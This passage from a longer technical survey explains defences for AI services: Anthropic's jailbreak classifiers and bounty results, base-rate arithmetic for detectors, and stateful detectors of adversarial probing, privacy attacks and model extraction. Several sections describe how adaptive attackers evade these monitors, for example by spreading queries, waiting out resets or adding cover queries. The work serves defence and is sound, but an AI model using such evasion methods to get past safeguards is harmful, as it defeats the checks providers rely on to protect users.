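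Anthropic first tested a prototype that put safety far ahead of convenience. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for practical use.

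One report seemed at first to have succeeded. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a software fault had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

A second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. In Anthropic's tests on computer-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate from 86% to less than 5%, but required 23.7% more computation. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The 183 participants had not attacked this version. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty programme had yielded one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

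### A cheap check before an expensive one

Reading the prompt and the answer separately turned out to be a weakness. "Heat it gently for two hours" could come from a recipe or from instructions for making a poison, and only the prompt shows which. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt, as Papernot proposed. Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

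To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Many false positives from the small classifier are acceptable, because a user whose request it flags by mistake will usually still get an answer.

The saving is easy to estimate. Let the larger classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The smaller one costs about a third of a unit, and it passes on about 10% of the traffic, so the average cost is

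$$\frac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

More than three quarters of this is the cost of the small classifier, which has to read everything. In the final design, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model writes, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies the activations $\psi_t$ at token $t$ by a list of weights $W$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability with the same function $\sigma$ that logistic regression uses:

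$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

The probe adds very little work because the model already computes the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that on an open model with 46 layers, the probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe's scores are averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not raise an alarm. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the average computation to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the amount with the small classifier.

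When the probe passes an exchange to the larger classifier, the final score is a weighted average of their two scores. This average works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

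| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

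The costs are relative to the system with separate classifiers. Anthropic says the final system costs roughly 1% as much to run as the protected model.

The reduction in cost is the best-supported of these results. The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. Three more in the final system would have raised its discovery rate above that of the separate classifiers. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. Experts outside the programme found some for the version with the small classifier, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

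Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so much of that drop did not come from the new design. But 0.05% is still a very low rate for a filter that runs on all traffic.

### Where to draw the line

A provider can also choose to block more than it needs to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only this "safety margin", not the content Anthropic wants to protect.

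Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and intervened in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, but it allows for far more interruptions. When a classifier intervened, a less capable model answered instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes one effect on independent tests, where Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

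Later that month, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Better definitions can reduce false positives without simply moving the threshold. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5, including everyday health questions. It then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced interventions on biology questions by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and ambiguous research questions, but gives no figure for how many it misses. For Fable 5.1, the next version, it kept a wide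 margin but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

If a service receives 100 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is hostile, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of only 0.1% will still produce mostly false alarms.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Legitimate | 99,990,000 | 99,990 |
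| Total | 100,000,000 | 108,990 |

About 8% of the flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, less than a tenth of what it was. Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even a true positive rate of 100% would raise the share of correct flags to only 9%.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's refusal rate. If the service refused 0.05% of 100 million requests, it would refuse 50,000. If 10,000 of the 100 million were hostile, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct, even if the classifier caught all of them. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic has not published the true share of hostile requests.

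A second detector can make flags much more accurate. Suppose it examines the 108,990 flagged requests with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag 8,100 hostile requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so 89% of its flags would be correct. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but if one classifier wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, the next often will too. It therefore matters that Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier tend to make different mistakes.

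An 8% chance that a flagged request is hostile may justify a second look or a polite refusal. It would be a poor reason to close an account, because the provider would be acting on about eleven legitimate requests for every hostile one.

### Queries that look ordinary

Bayes' rule shows how much a flag is worth. The odds that a request is hostile, after the detector flags it, are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

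In the example above, the detector multiplies the odds by 900, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 9 in 100. It can do this because hostile requests differ from legitimate ones in their content.

Some extraction queries also differ in this way, such as requests for a model's internal reasoning, which Anthropic screens for separately. Many others are ordinary questions, as when a company sends Claude the real questions of its own chatbot's users and trains on the answers. A filter that flagged 90% of these would also flag 90% of the same questions from honest customers, so the ratio would be 1 and a flag would not change the odds. A better classifier cannot solve this problem, because the text is the same in both cases.

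Other queries contain a weak clue. Suppose extraction campaigns are twice as likely as honest customers to use a certain kind of prompt. One such prompt raises the odds of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which is too small an increase to justify refusing it. But if fourteen prompts each double the odds, the odds rise by a factor of $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, and an attack becomes more likely than not. This calculation only works if the service knows that the fourteen prompts came from the same source and each prompt adds new evidence. An honest company that puts all its questions into one template would send fourteen such prompts in one morning, and the last thirteen would add almost no evidence to the first.

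## Detecting adversarial probing from the history of queries

A service can combine weak evidence from several queries only if it can tell which queries belong together. In adversarial probing, it can often do this by comparing the inputs, because someone searching for an adversarial example sends many nearly identical ones. A service that stores past queries can look for these near-copies even when each input looks harmless.

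### Why a search produces near-copies

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label a photograph of a dog as a cat, using changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker sends slightly altered copies to find out which changes push the output towards "cat".

If the service returns only labels, each answer reveals little, so the attacker needs many of them. For example, the attacker might send 50 randomly altered copies of one image and count the labels. If 30 come back as "cat", the estimated score for "cat" is 60%. The attacker tests several ways of changing the image like this, alters it slightly in the best way found, and repeats.

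Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that an attack's queries have to be close together, because each step is small and the measurements are useful only near the current image. Ordinary queries are much farther apart. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs.

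### Distance to an account's earlier queries

Chen and colleagues built what they believed was the first detector to use this signal. It works as follows.

1. The service stores each account's queries for a limited time, such as 100 hours.

2. When a new image $x$ arrives, a neural network called an encoder, $E$, turns it into a list of 256 numbers.

3. The service finds the $k$ stored images from the same account whose lists are closest to the new one, and takes the average distance:

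$$D(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(x)-E(x_i)\rVert$$

4. If $D(x)$ is below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack, clears the account's stored queries and closes the account.

The encoder is there because pixels are a poor basis for comparison. Shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes most of its pixel values, but it is still the same photograph. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of images. Some pairs consisted of an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy, with encodings $e_i$ and $e_p$. Others consisted of two different images, with encodings $e_j$ and $e_n$. Training minimised

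$$\lVert e_i-e_p\rVert^2+\max\left(0,\;m^2-\lVert e_j-e_n\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term pulls an image and its copy together. The second pushes different images apart only while the distance between them is less than $m$.

A larger $k$ allows a higher threshold without more false positives, but the detector cannot flag anything until it has stored $k$ queries. The benefit levelled off at about 50, so Chen and colleagues chose $k = 50$. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone sent them all in random order.

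They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, against two standard attacks that need only labels. NES sends altered copies of an image to estimate which direction to change it in, much as described above. The Boundary Attack starts from an image of the attacker's target class and gradually moves it towards the original photograph while keeping the target label.

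| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks always succeeded if the attacker could keep opening accounts, so Chen and colleagues counted each detection as an account the attacker has to replace. Both attacks triggered one detection every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for this detector because it needs 50 stored queries to compare with.

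At $20 an account, the 288 accounts needed for one Boundary Attack would cost $5,760. The queries would cost about $22 at Google's price for image recognition at the time, $1.50 per thousand. The defence is much weaker against an attacker who can get accounts for a few cents each.

Chen and colleagues also designed attacks to evade their own detector. The most effective one succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average, so each account lasted about 138 queries instead of 51. When they replaced the encoder with a plain pixel comparison, the same attack triggered only 12 detections.

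A false positive rate of 0.1% is high if the penalty is losing the account. If each query independently had that chance of a false flag, a customer who sent 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of losing the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

Keeping a separate history for each account also fails when the attacker is not the account holder. If online shops hold the accounts with a fraud classifier's provider, a fraudster who tries stolen cards at 50 shops leaves only a few attempts in each shop's history. If the provider noticed the attempts, it would close the account of a shop that had done nothing wrong.

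### Fingerprints compared across all accounts

Blacklight compares each query with the stored queries of all customers, so it does not matter how many Sybil accounts the attacker uses. Comparing images directly is slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes on an ordinary server to compare one photograph with a million others, so Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint.

1. It rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, to steps of 50. Most small alterations disappear at this point.

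2. It writes the values out in a single row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each has 3,072 values and so 3,053 overlapping runs. For large photographs, Blacklight uses runs of 50.

3. It combines each run with a secret random value, called a salt, and computes a hash. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the pixels.

4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.

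5. It flags the image if more than 25 of these hashes also appear in the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

Near-copies have similar fingerprints because each pixel value affects only a few runs. If one pixel changes enough to alter its rounded value, at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes change, including an average of about 0.3 of the 50 in the fingerprint. Two unrelated photographs rarely have any hashes in common. Without the salt, an attacker cannot calculate which runs will be in the fingerprint.

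To find matches quickly, the service can keep a table that lists, for each hash, the earlier queries containing it. It looks up the new image's 50 hashes and finds the earlier query that comes up most often. This takes 50 lookups however many queries the table holds, provided few queries share any given hash. In the tests, checking an image against 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds. A million fingerprints take up about two gigabytes. The provider does not have to keep its customers' images.

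Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four tasks, including reading handwritten digits and recognising traffic signs. Blacklight detected every attack before the attack succeeded, usually within the first seven queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack took longer, between 19 and 48 queries on average. The false positive rate was below 0.1%.

Blacklight rejects the queries it flags but leaves the account open. The table compares Blacklight with the older detector on CIFAR-10, for an attacker who keeps sending queries after each rejection. HopSkipJump is a faster attack related to the Boundary Attack.

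| Attack | Attack queries flagged, Chen and colleagues | Attack queries flagged, Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded, Chen and colleagues | Attacks that succeeded, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older detector, which clears its records after every flag and so can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%. It was meant to stop attackers by closing their accounts. But if accounts are cheap, rejecting individual queries is the better approach. It also harms honest customers less, since they lose only one answer to a false flag rather than their account.

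Blacklight has to clear its store periodically, for example once a day, and an attacker could wait for each reset before continuing. In the tests, the fastest attack needed 1,092 resets, which would take about three years at one reset a day.

### Security cameras and the cost of a stricter threshold

Some honest customers also send near-copies. Suppose a warehouse sends a still from its security camera to a classifier every second to check whether anyone is there. On a quiet night, thousands of consecutive images will be almost identical.

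Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of attack queries and 100 sequences of camera stills, each 50 images long. In the test with large photographs, Blacklight's standard settings flagged all the attacks but also 96 of the camera sequences. After they tuned the settings for the best overall accuracy, Blacklight flagged none of the camera sequences but caught only 41 of the attacks.

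Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit on how well any stateful detector can do if it computes features $H(x)$ of each input and flags two inputs whose features are within a distance $\tau$ of each other. They assumed that the distance between two inputs' features is always between $K_L$ and $K_U$ times the distance between the inputs.

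Let $M$ be the average distance between two legitimate inputs, and let $\alpha$ be the false positive rate, here the chance that the detector flags a pair of them. The detector flags every pair whose inputs are within $\tau/K_U$ of each other. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs farther apart than this is at most $MK_U/\tau$. Since the detector leaves a share $1-\alpha$ of the pairs alone, and all of these are farther apart,

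$$1-\alpha\leq\frac{MK_U}{\tau},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\tau\leq\frac{K_UM}{1-\alpha}$$

The detector can flag an altered copy only if the alteration $\delta$ is no larger than $\tau/K_L$. Its true positive rate is therefore at most

$$\Pr\left(\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

This ceiling is lower if the provider requires fewer false positives, if legitimate inputs are closer together, or if the attacker makes larger alterations. For ordinary photographs, $M$ is much larger than a typical alteration, so the ceiling is close to 100%. For a camera that sends almost the same picture every second, $M$ may be small enough for the ceiling to matter.

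The false positive rate in the formula applies to a single pair, but a service compares each query with everything in its store. If one pair in ten million matches by accident and the store holds a million queries, about 10% of honest queries will match a stored query. Li and colleagues measured Blacklight's false positives on test collections of 10,000 to 50,000 images, so the rate could be higher at a busy service with a larger store.

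Hooda and colleagues then measured Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on up to a million images. At every setting, catching more of the altered copies meant more false positives, and the trade-off got worse as the alterations grew. Larger alterations therefore make an attacker harder to detect, but they also give the attacker a poorer estimate of which direction to move in.

Li and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off when they let the Boundary Attack make changes four times as large as usual. Blacklight then caught 40% of the attacks. Lowering the required number of matching hashes from 25 to 15 raised the detection rate to 95%, but also raised the false positive rate from practically zero to 0.74%.

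### Judging a group of queries together

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that research from 2023 showed attackers who adapt to these detectors can restore success rates of 99% or more. Blacklight and PIHA judge each query by its closest match, so a query passes if no single match is close enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed looking at how whole groups of queries are connected.

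One detection system links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is so low that it could easily be chance. It weights each link by the share of hashes the two queries have in common. Honest queries mostly remain unlinked or form small, irregular groups. An attack produces a growing tree, in which many queries cluster around one image, then many more around the next image the attacker moves to.

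The score of a group $G$ is the sum of the weights $w_e$ of its links:

$$S(G)=\sum_{e\in G}w_e$$

Suppose a customer accidentally sends the same photograph twice. The two queries form a group with one link of weight 1, so the score is 1. An attacker who keeps the similarity between queries at 0.3 would stay below Blacklight's threshold of half the hashes. But 200 such queries would form a group with 199 links of weight 0.3, for a score of about 60.

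The system uses a standard statistical test to find groups with unusually high scores. A small neural network then classifies each group as a likely attack or not, based on its shape and weights. In one set of tests, removing the neural network step raised the average false positive rate from zero to 5.29%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks, adapted to the detector, on four image datasets. The attacks succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, but only 4.08% against the new system. The new system also produced fewer false positives on honest queries with similar images. On frames from videos of people's faces, its false positive rate was 0.23%, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight.

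The system needs about 20 queries on average before it can decide, compared with five for Blacklight. It examines only groups of more than 15 queries, and some attacks on small photographs finish within ten. This explains the two highest success rates against it, 18% and 20%. The neural network had also learned from examples of the same six attacks, so the results may not carry over to an attack with a different pattern. The adaptive attacks in the test were designed to get around detectors that judge one query at a time, so an attacker who adapted to the group score would be a harder test.

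With ordinary attacks, the system flagged 96% of the attack queries and 0.04% of the legitimate ones. Even at these rates, if only one query in 10,000 were an attack, about four in five flagged queries would be legitimate.

### Changes in the scores over time

Lee and colleagues use the model's answers to distinguish an attacker's queries from a security camera's. Even if customers see only labels, the provider can record the confidence scores behind them. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift. The confidence that a picture shows a stop sign might go from 97% to 95%, 92% and 88% as the attacker makes progress. For a camera pointed at an unchanging scene, it might go from 91% to 94%, 92% and 93%.

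Their detector first collects groups of at least 15 similar queries. It can afford a loose definition of "similar", because the next step removes many of the false positives. That step takes the class the model predicted for the group's first image and follows the confidence in that class through the whole group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for whether successive values are related:

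$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $r_k$ is the correlation between scores that are $k$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. If the scores vary independently, $Q$ is usually small. The detector flags the group if a $Q$ this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

On the sequences that had caused trouble for Blacklight, this detector flagged all 100 attacks and none of the 100 camera sequences. However, this result depends on what the camera records. If someone walks towards the camera or it gets dark, the model's confidence that the picture contains a person may rise steadily, much as it would in an attack.

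Lee and colleagues' other results are harder to interpret. In a test that mixed attacks with ordinary traffic, they report an average false positive rate of 6% for large photographs, but they define this rate in one place as the share of honest queries that the detector flags and in another as the share of flags that are wrong. They also shuffled the camera stills in this test, which would remove any gradual change in the scores.

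Lee and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks against the detector's similarity check on 20 images from each of two collections, and neither attack ever succeeded. Their versions of the attacks also never succeeded against Blacklight on small photographs, although Li, Zhang and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same attacks against Blacklight on the same collection. Lee and colleagues may have tested weaker versions of the attacks.

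### Attacks on the privacy of training data

Near-copies also appear in attacks that try to learn about a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data, which could reveal, for example, that someone was a patient at a certain clinic. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the data looked like, such as the face of a person the model recognises.

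Membership inference can work with labels alone because a model's answer is often more stable around examples it was trained on. The attacker alters an input in many small ways and sees how easily the label changes. Inversion with labels alone also takes many related queries, because the attacker improves a reconstructed image gradually.

*PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) detects both. It encodes each image with a publicly available neural network and compares it with the last 5,000 queries to the model from all users. To save time, it first groups the encodings by a hash that tends to be the same for similar inputs, then finds the query's two nearest neighbours within its group. If their average distance from the query is below a threshold, PrivMon rejects the query.

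The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. Guessing would give 50% for membership inference and practically zero for reconstructing faces.

| Attack | No defence | Blacklight | PrivMon | PrivMon's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, by searching for the nearest change of label (CIFAR-100) | 95.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Membership, with rotated copies (CIFAR-10) | 80.8% | 73.6% | 50.0% | 1.6% |
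| Membership, with shifted copies (CIFAR-100) | 91.6% | 91.7% | 73.9% | 4.5% |
| Reconstruction of faces (CelebA) | 89.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |

Blacklight did as well as PrivMon when the attacker's images differed only slightly in their pixels. It did badly with rotated and shifted copies, since these change most runs of pixels, but PrivMon's encoder recognised many of them. PrivMon had more false positives than Blacklight in the test with shifted copies (4.5% against 2.0%), but slightly fewer in the test with rotated copies (1.6% against 2.0%).

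Ko and colleagues calculated how thinly an attacker can spread the queries. If a service receives $Q$ queries a day and an attack needs $N$ queries within $T$ days, one in every $QT/N$ queries is an attack query on average. With a million queries a day and an attack of 50,000 queries over 30 days, that is one in 600. Some window of 5,000 queries must contain at least nine attack queries. To have only one in each window, the attacker would need 250 days.

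But the nine queries might each concern a different person, and so not resemble each other. PrivMon usually failed when an attacker pursued many targets at once. Enlarging the window to 100,000 queries restored much of the protection but raised the false positive rate to 5–10%.

Ko and colleagues showed that an attacker can use frames from a video to infer membership with about 90% accuracy, and concluded that a privacy monitor should flag similar frames rather than ignore them. Whether flagging the warehouse's camera is a mistake therefore depends partly on which attack the provider is worried about.

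### From images to text

These methods were designed for and tested on images. Li, Shan and colleagues left speech and language to future work. Someone may probe a language model's safeguards by rewording a refused request until one version gets an answer. To link these versions, the detector has to compare their meaning rather than their wording.

Honest users of language models also send many nearly identical queries. An AI agent working on a task often sends the whole conversation so far with each request, so consecutive requests share most of their text. A developer whose harmless request was refused may also reword it and try again, as Anthropic recommends. That developer's query history could look much like that of someone testing the safeguards, at least for the first few attempts.

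### Attacks with little or no history

A detector of this kind needs a history of queries to examine. Chen and colleagues note that their detector cannot, by definition, catch an adversarial example prepared on a different model, because the service receives only the finished input.

They suggested combining the detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples prepared against several other models. In their tests, this reduced the success rate of one type of prepared attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it nearly doubled the model's error rate on ordinary images, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

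An attacker who does not care which input the model gets wrong needs no search. Chen and colleagues' original classifier was right 92% of the time, so someone sending ordinary photographs could expect to find a mistake after about 13, even if the photographs did not resemble one another.

A detector that looks for near-duplicate queries may miss an attacker who first extracts a copy of the model and then searches the copy for adversarial inputs, because extraction queries tend to be spread out.

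## Detecting model extraction from one stream of queries

Two extraction queries may have nothing in common, so the evidence is in how the queries are distributed. Together, an attacker's queries may cover the possible inputs in a way that an honest customer's would not.

### Efficient attackers leave a pattern

The visibility of the pattern depends on how the attacker chooses the queries. *Lecture 19* of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning (Ozer and Yun, 2026) gives a simple example, in which a classifier labels points on a circle according to their side of a line through the centre. Locating the line with an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ random points, because only points close to the line help. An attacker who chooses the points can halve the remaining range with each query, and so needs on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. For an error of 0.001,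 that is roughly a thousand random points or a dozen chosen ones.

Machine-learning researchers call this active learning, because the learner picks the examples it wants labelled. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) showed that active-learning algorithms can extract both linear and non-linear classifiers, even if the attacker starts with no data and has to invent every query.

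An honest customer would hardly ever send a dozen queries chosen to close in on the model's decision boundary. An attacker who sends ordinary inputs is harder to notice but needs more queries.

*Fraternal Twins* (2017) used this clue in an early detector for decision trees. The detector puts a security margin around the tree's boundaries and flags users who send too many queries inside it. When the service blocked suspicious users, the extraction stopped almost immediately. An attacker can hide by adding harmless cover queries, and the paper tested an attacker who sent 40 of them for each real one, but they slow the extraction. Tramèr and colleagues copied one of BigML's trees with 4,013 queries in 35 minutes. With 40 cover queries for each, the same extraction would take about 165,000 queries and nearly 24 hours.

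### Measuring what a user could have learned

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2018) proposed a monitor that estimates how much of a model a user could have reconstructed so far. The monitor observes both the queries and the answers. It can measure either information gain, which is how much the answers reveal about the model, or how much of the feature space (the range of possible inputs) the queries cover.

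Suppose a decision tree sorts loan applications into 20 groups. A bank that lends mostly to students may only ever receive answers from six groups, however many applications it sends. A user who has received answers from 19 of the 20 knows nearly the whole tree. The monitor can also estimate how much of the tree several users know together, in case they are colluding.

Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on decision trees and neural networks, using public datasets and BigML's service, and reported that it needs little computation. The monitor comes close to the limit on exposure that a reference monitor can enforce, according to Schneider's analysis. It has the same drawback as that limit, because a large bank with all kinds of customers will eventually cover all 20 groups too.

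### Distances between queries

PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, uses only the queries. It tests whether the distances between an account's queries follow a normal distribution.

The reasoning is that natural inputs differ from one another in many unrelated ways, so most distances between them are near the average, and very small or very large distances are rare. An attacker may instead start from a few photographs and make hundreds of altered versions of each. The versions of one photograph are all about the same small distance apart, while versions of different photographs are far apart, so a chart of the distances has two peaks instead of one.

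This test ignores where the queries lie. Someone who sends holiday photographs to a traffic-sign classifier may still produce a bell curve. Pal, Gupta and colleagues wrote in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) that PRADA works only against attackers who make their queries by altering or blending genuine inputs. They considered attackers who use unrelated images, whom PRADA misses, the most potent kind.

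SEAT, another detector from 2021, also looks for similarity among queries. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) gives its full name as "Similarity Encoder by Adversarial Training". Like the encoder that Chen and colleagues used against probing, a similarity encoder helps most when the attacker derives many queries from a few original inputs.

### VarDetect

Pal and colleagues' detector, VarDetect, compares a user's queries with the model's training data. It uses a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list.

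1. The provider creates a set of outliers by mixing each training image with random noise, in varying proportions.

2. It trains the autoencoder to represent training images by lists of 32 numbers close to 0, and outliers by lists of numbers close to 5.

3. The service keeps each user's latest 100 queries and encodes them.

4. It measures how far these encodings, as a group, differ from those of the training images. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it alerts the security team.

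The part of the training objective that separates the two groups is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_C}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu(x),\sigma(x)^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\right)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_O}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu(x),\sigma(x)^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(5,1)\right)\right]$$

The encoder represents an image $x$ by a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and spread $\sigma(x)$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far this distribution is from the intended one. $D_C$ is the training data and $D_O$ is the set of outliers. The provider does not need examples of real attacks, which an earlier detector required.

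Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. They simulated three kinds of attacker, who sent random noise, altered versions of genuine images, or unrelated photographs. They also simulated two kinds of honest user, one who sent the kind of images the model was trained on and one who sent similar images from classes the model had never seen, such as unfamiliar traffic signs.

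With a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect let both kinds of honest user through and detected all three attackers. At 0.25, it let through only the first kind of honest user. Random noise was by far the easiest to detect, and unrelated photographs were the hardest. Pal and colleagues also reported that VarDetect detected two kinds of attacker who knew about it and adapted, and that the copies attackers made while it was running performed poorly.

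These results depend on Pal and colleagues' assumption that honest users have genuine data and attackers have little or none. An attacker with plenty of real traffic-sign photographs would count as an honest user in this experiment. Dziedzic and colleagues' puzzles failed against the same kind of attacker, one with suitable pictures.

VarDetect also does nothing until a user's queue is full. With a queue of 100 queries per account, that is too late to protect a fraud model with 30 features, which an attacker can copy with 31 queries.

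### Comparing a window of traffic with past traffic

The detectors described so far were built for classifiers. In June 2026, Shuze Liu, Qianwen Guo and Yushun Dong proposed one for language models in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. It needs a collection of past queries that the provider believes to be legitimate, but no special encoder or examples of attacks.

1. The provider turns each past query into an embedding, using a small, publicly available model for sentences.

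2. It draws two random batches from these embeddings and measures how much they differ. It repeats this 1,000 times to learn how much legitimate batches differ by chance.

3. It sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of these differences exceed.

4. When a new window of 1,500 queries has come in, the service embeds them, compares them with 20 random batches of past queries, and averages the 20 results. It flags the window if the average is above the threshold.

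The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which VarDetect also uses. It starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two embeddings as a number between 0 and 1. The usual choice is

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. Liu, Guo and Dong average four kernels with different bandwidths so that the result does not depend on a single choice.

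For a batch $X$ of $m$ past queries and a batch $Y$ of $n$ new ones, the squared MMD is estimated by

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity between two past queries, and the second is the average similarity between two new ones. The third term, which is subtracted, is twice the average similarity between a past query and a new one. If the past and new queries come from the same distribution, all three averages are about the same and the result is close to 0. For example, if each average is 0.4, the result is $0.4+0.4-0.8=0$.

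Now suppose an attacker sends 1,500 medical questions to a service whose customers ask about everything. The attacker's questions resemble one another more than usual, with an average similarity of 0.6, but resemble past traffic less, with an average of 0.35. The squared MMD is $0.4+0.6-0.7=0.3$.

### What happens when honest queries dilute the attack

A window may contain many customers' queries, of which only a share $\rho$ belong to the attack. The kernel in effect assigns each query a point in a large abstract space, and the MMD is the distance between the average points of the two batches. If $\mu_b$ is the average point of legitimate queries and $\mu_a$ that of attack queries, the average of a mixed window is $(1-\rho)\mu_b+\rho\mu_a$. Its distance from $\mu_b$ is $\rho$ times the distance between $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, so

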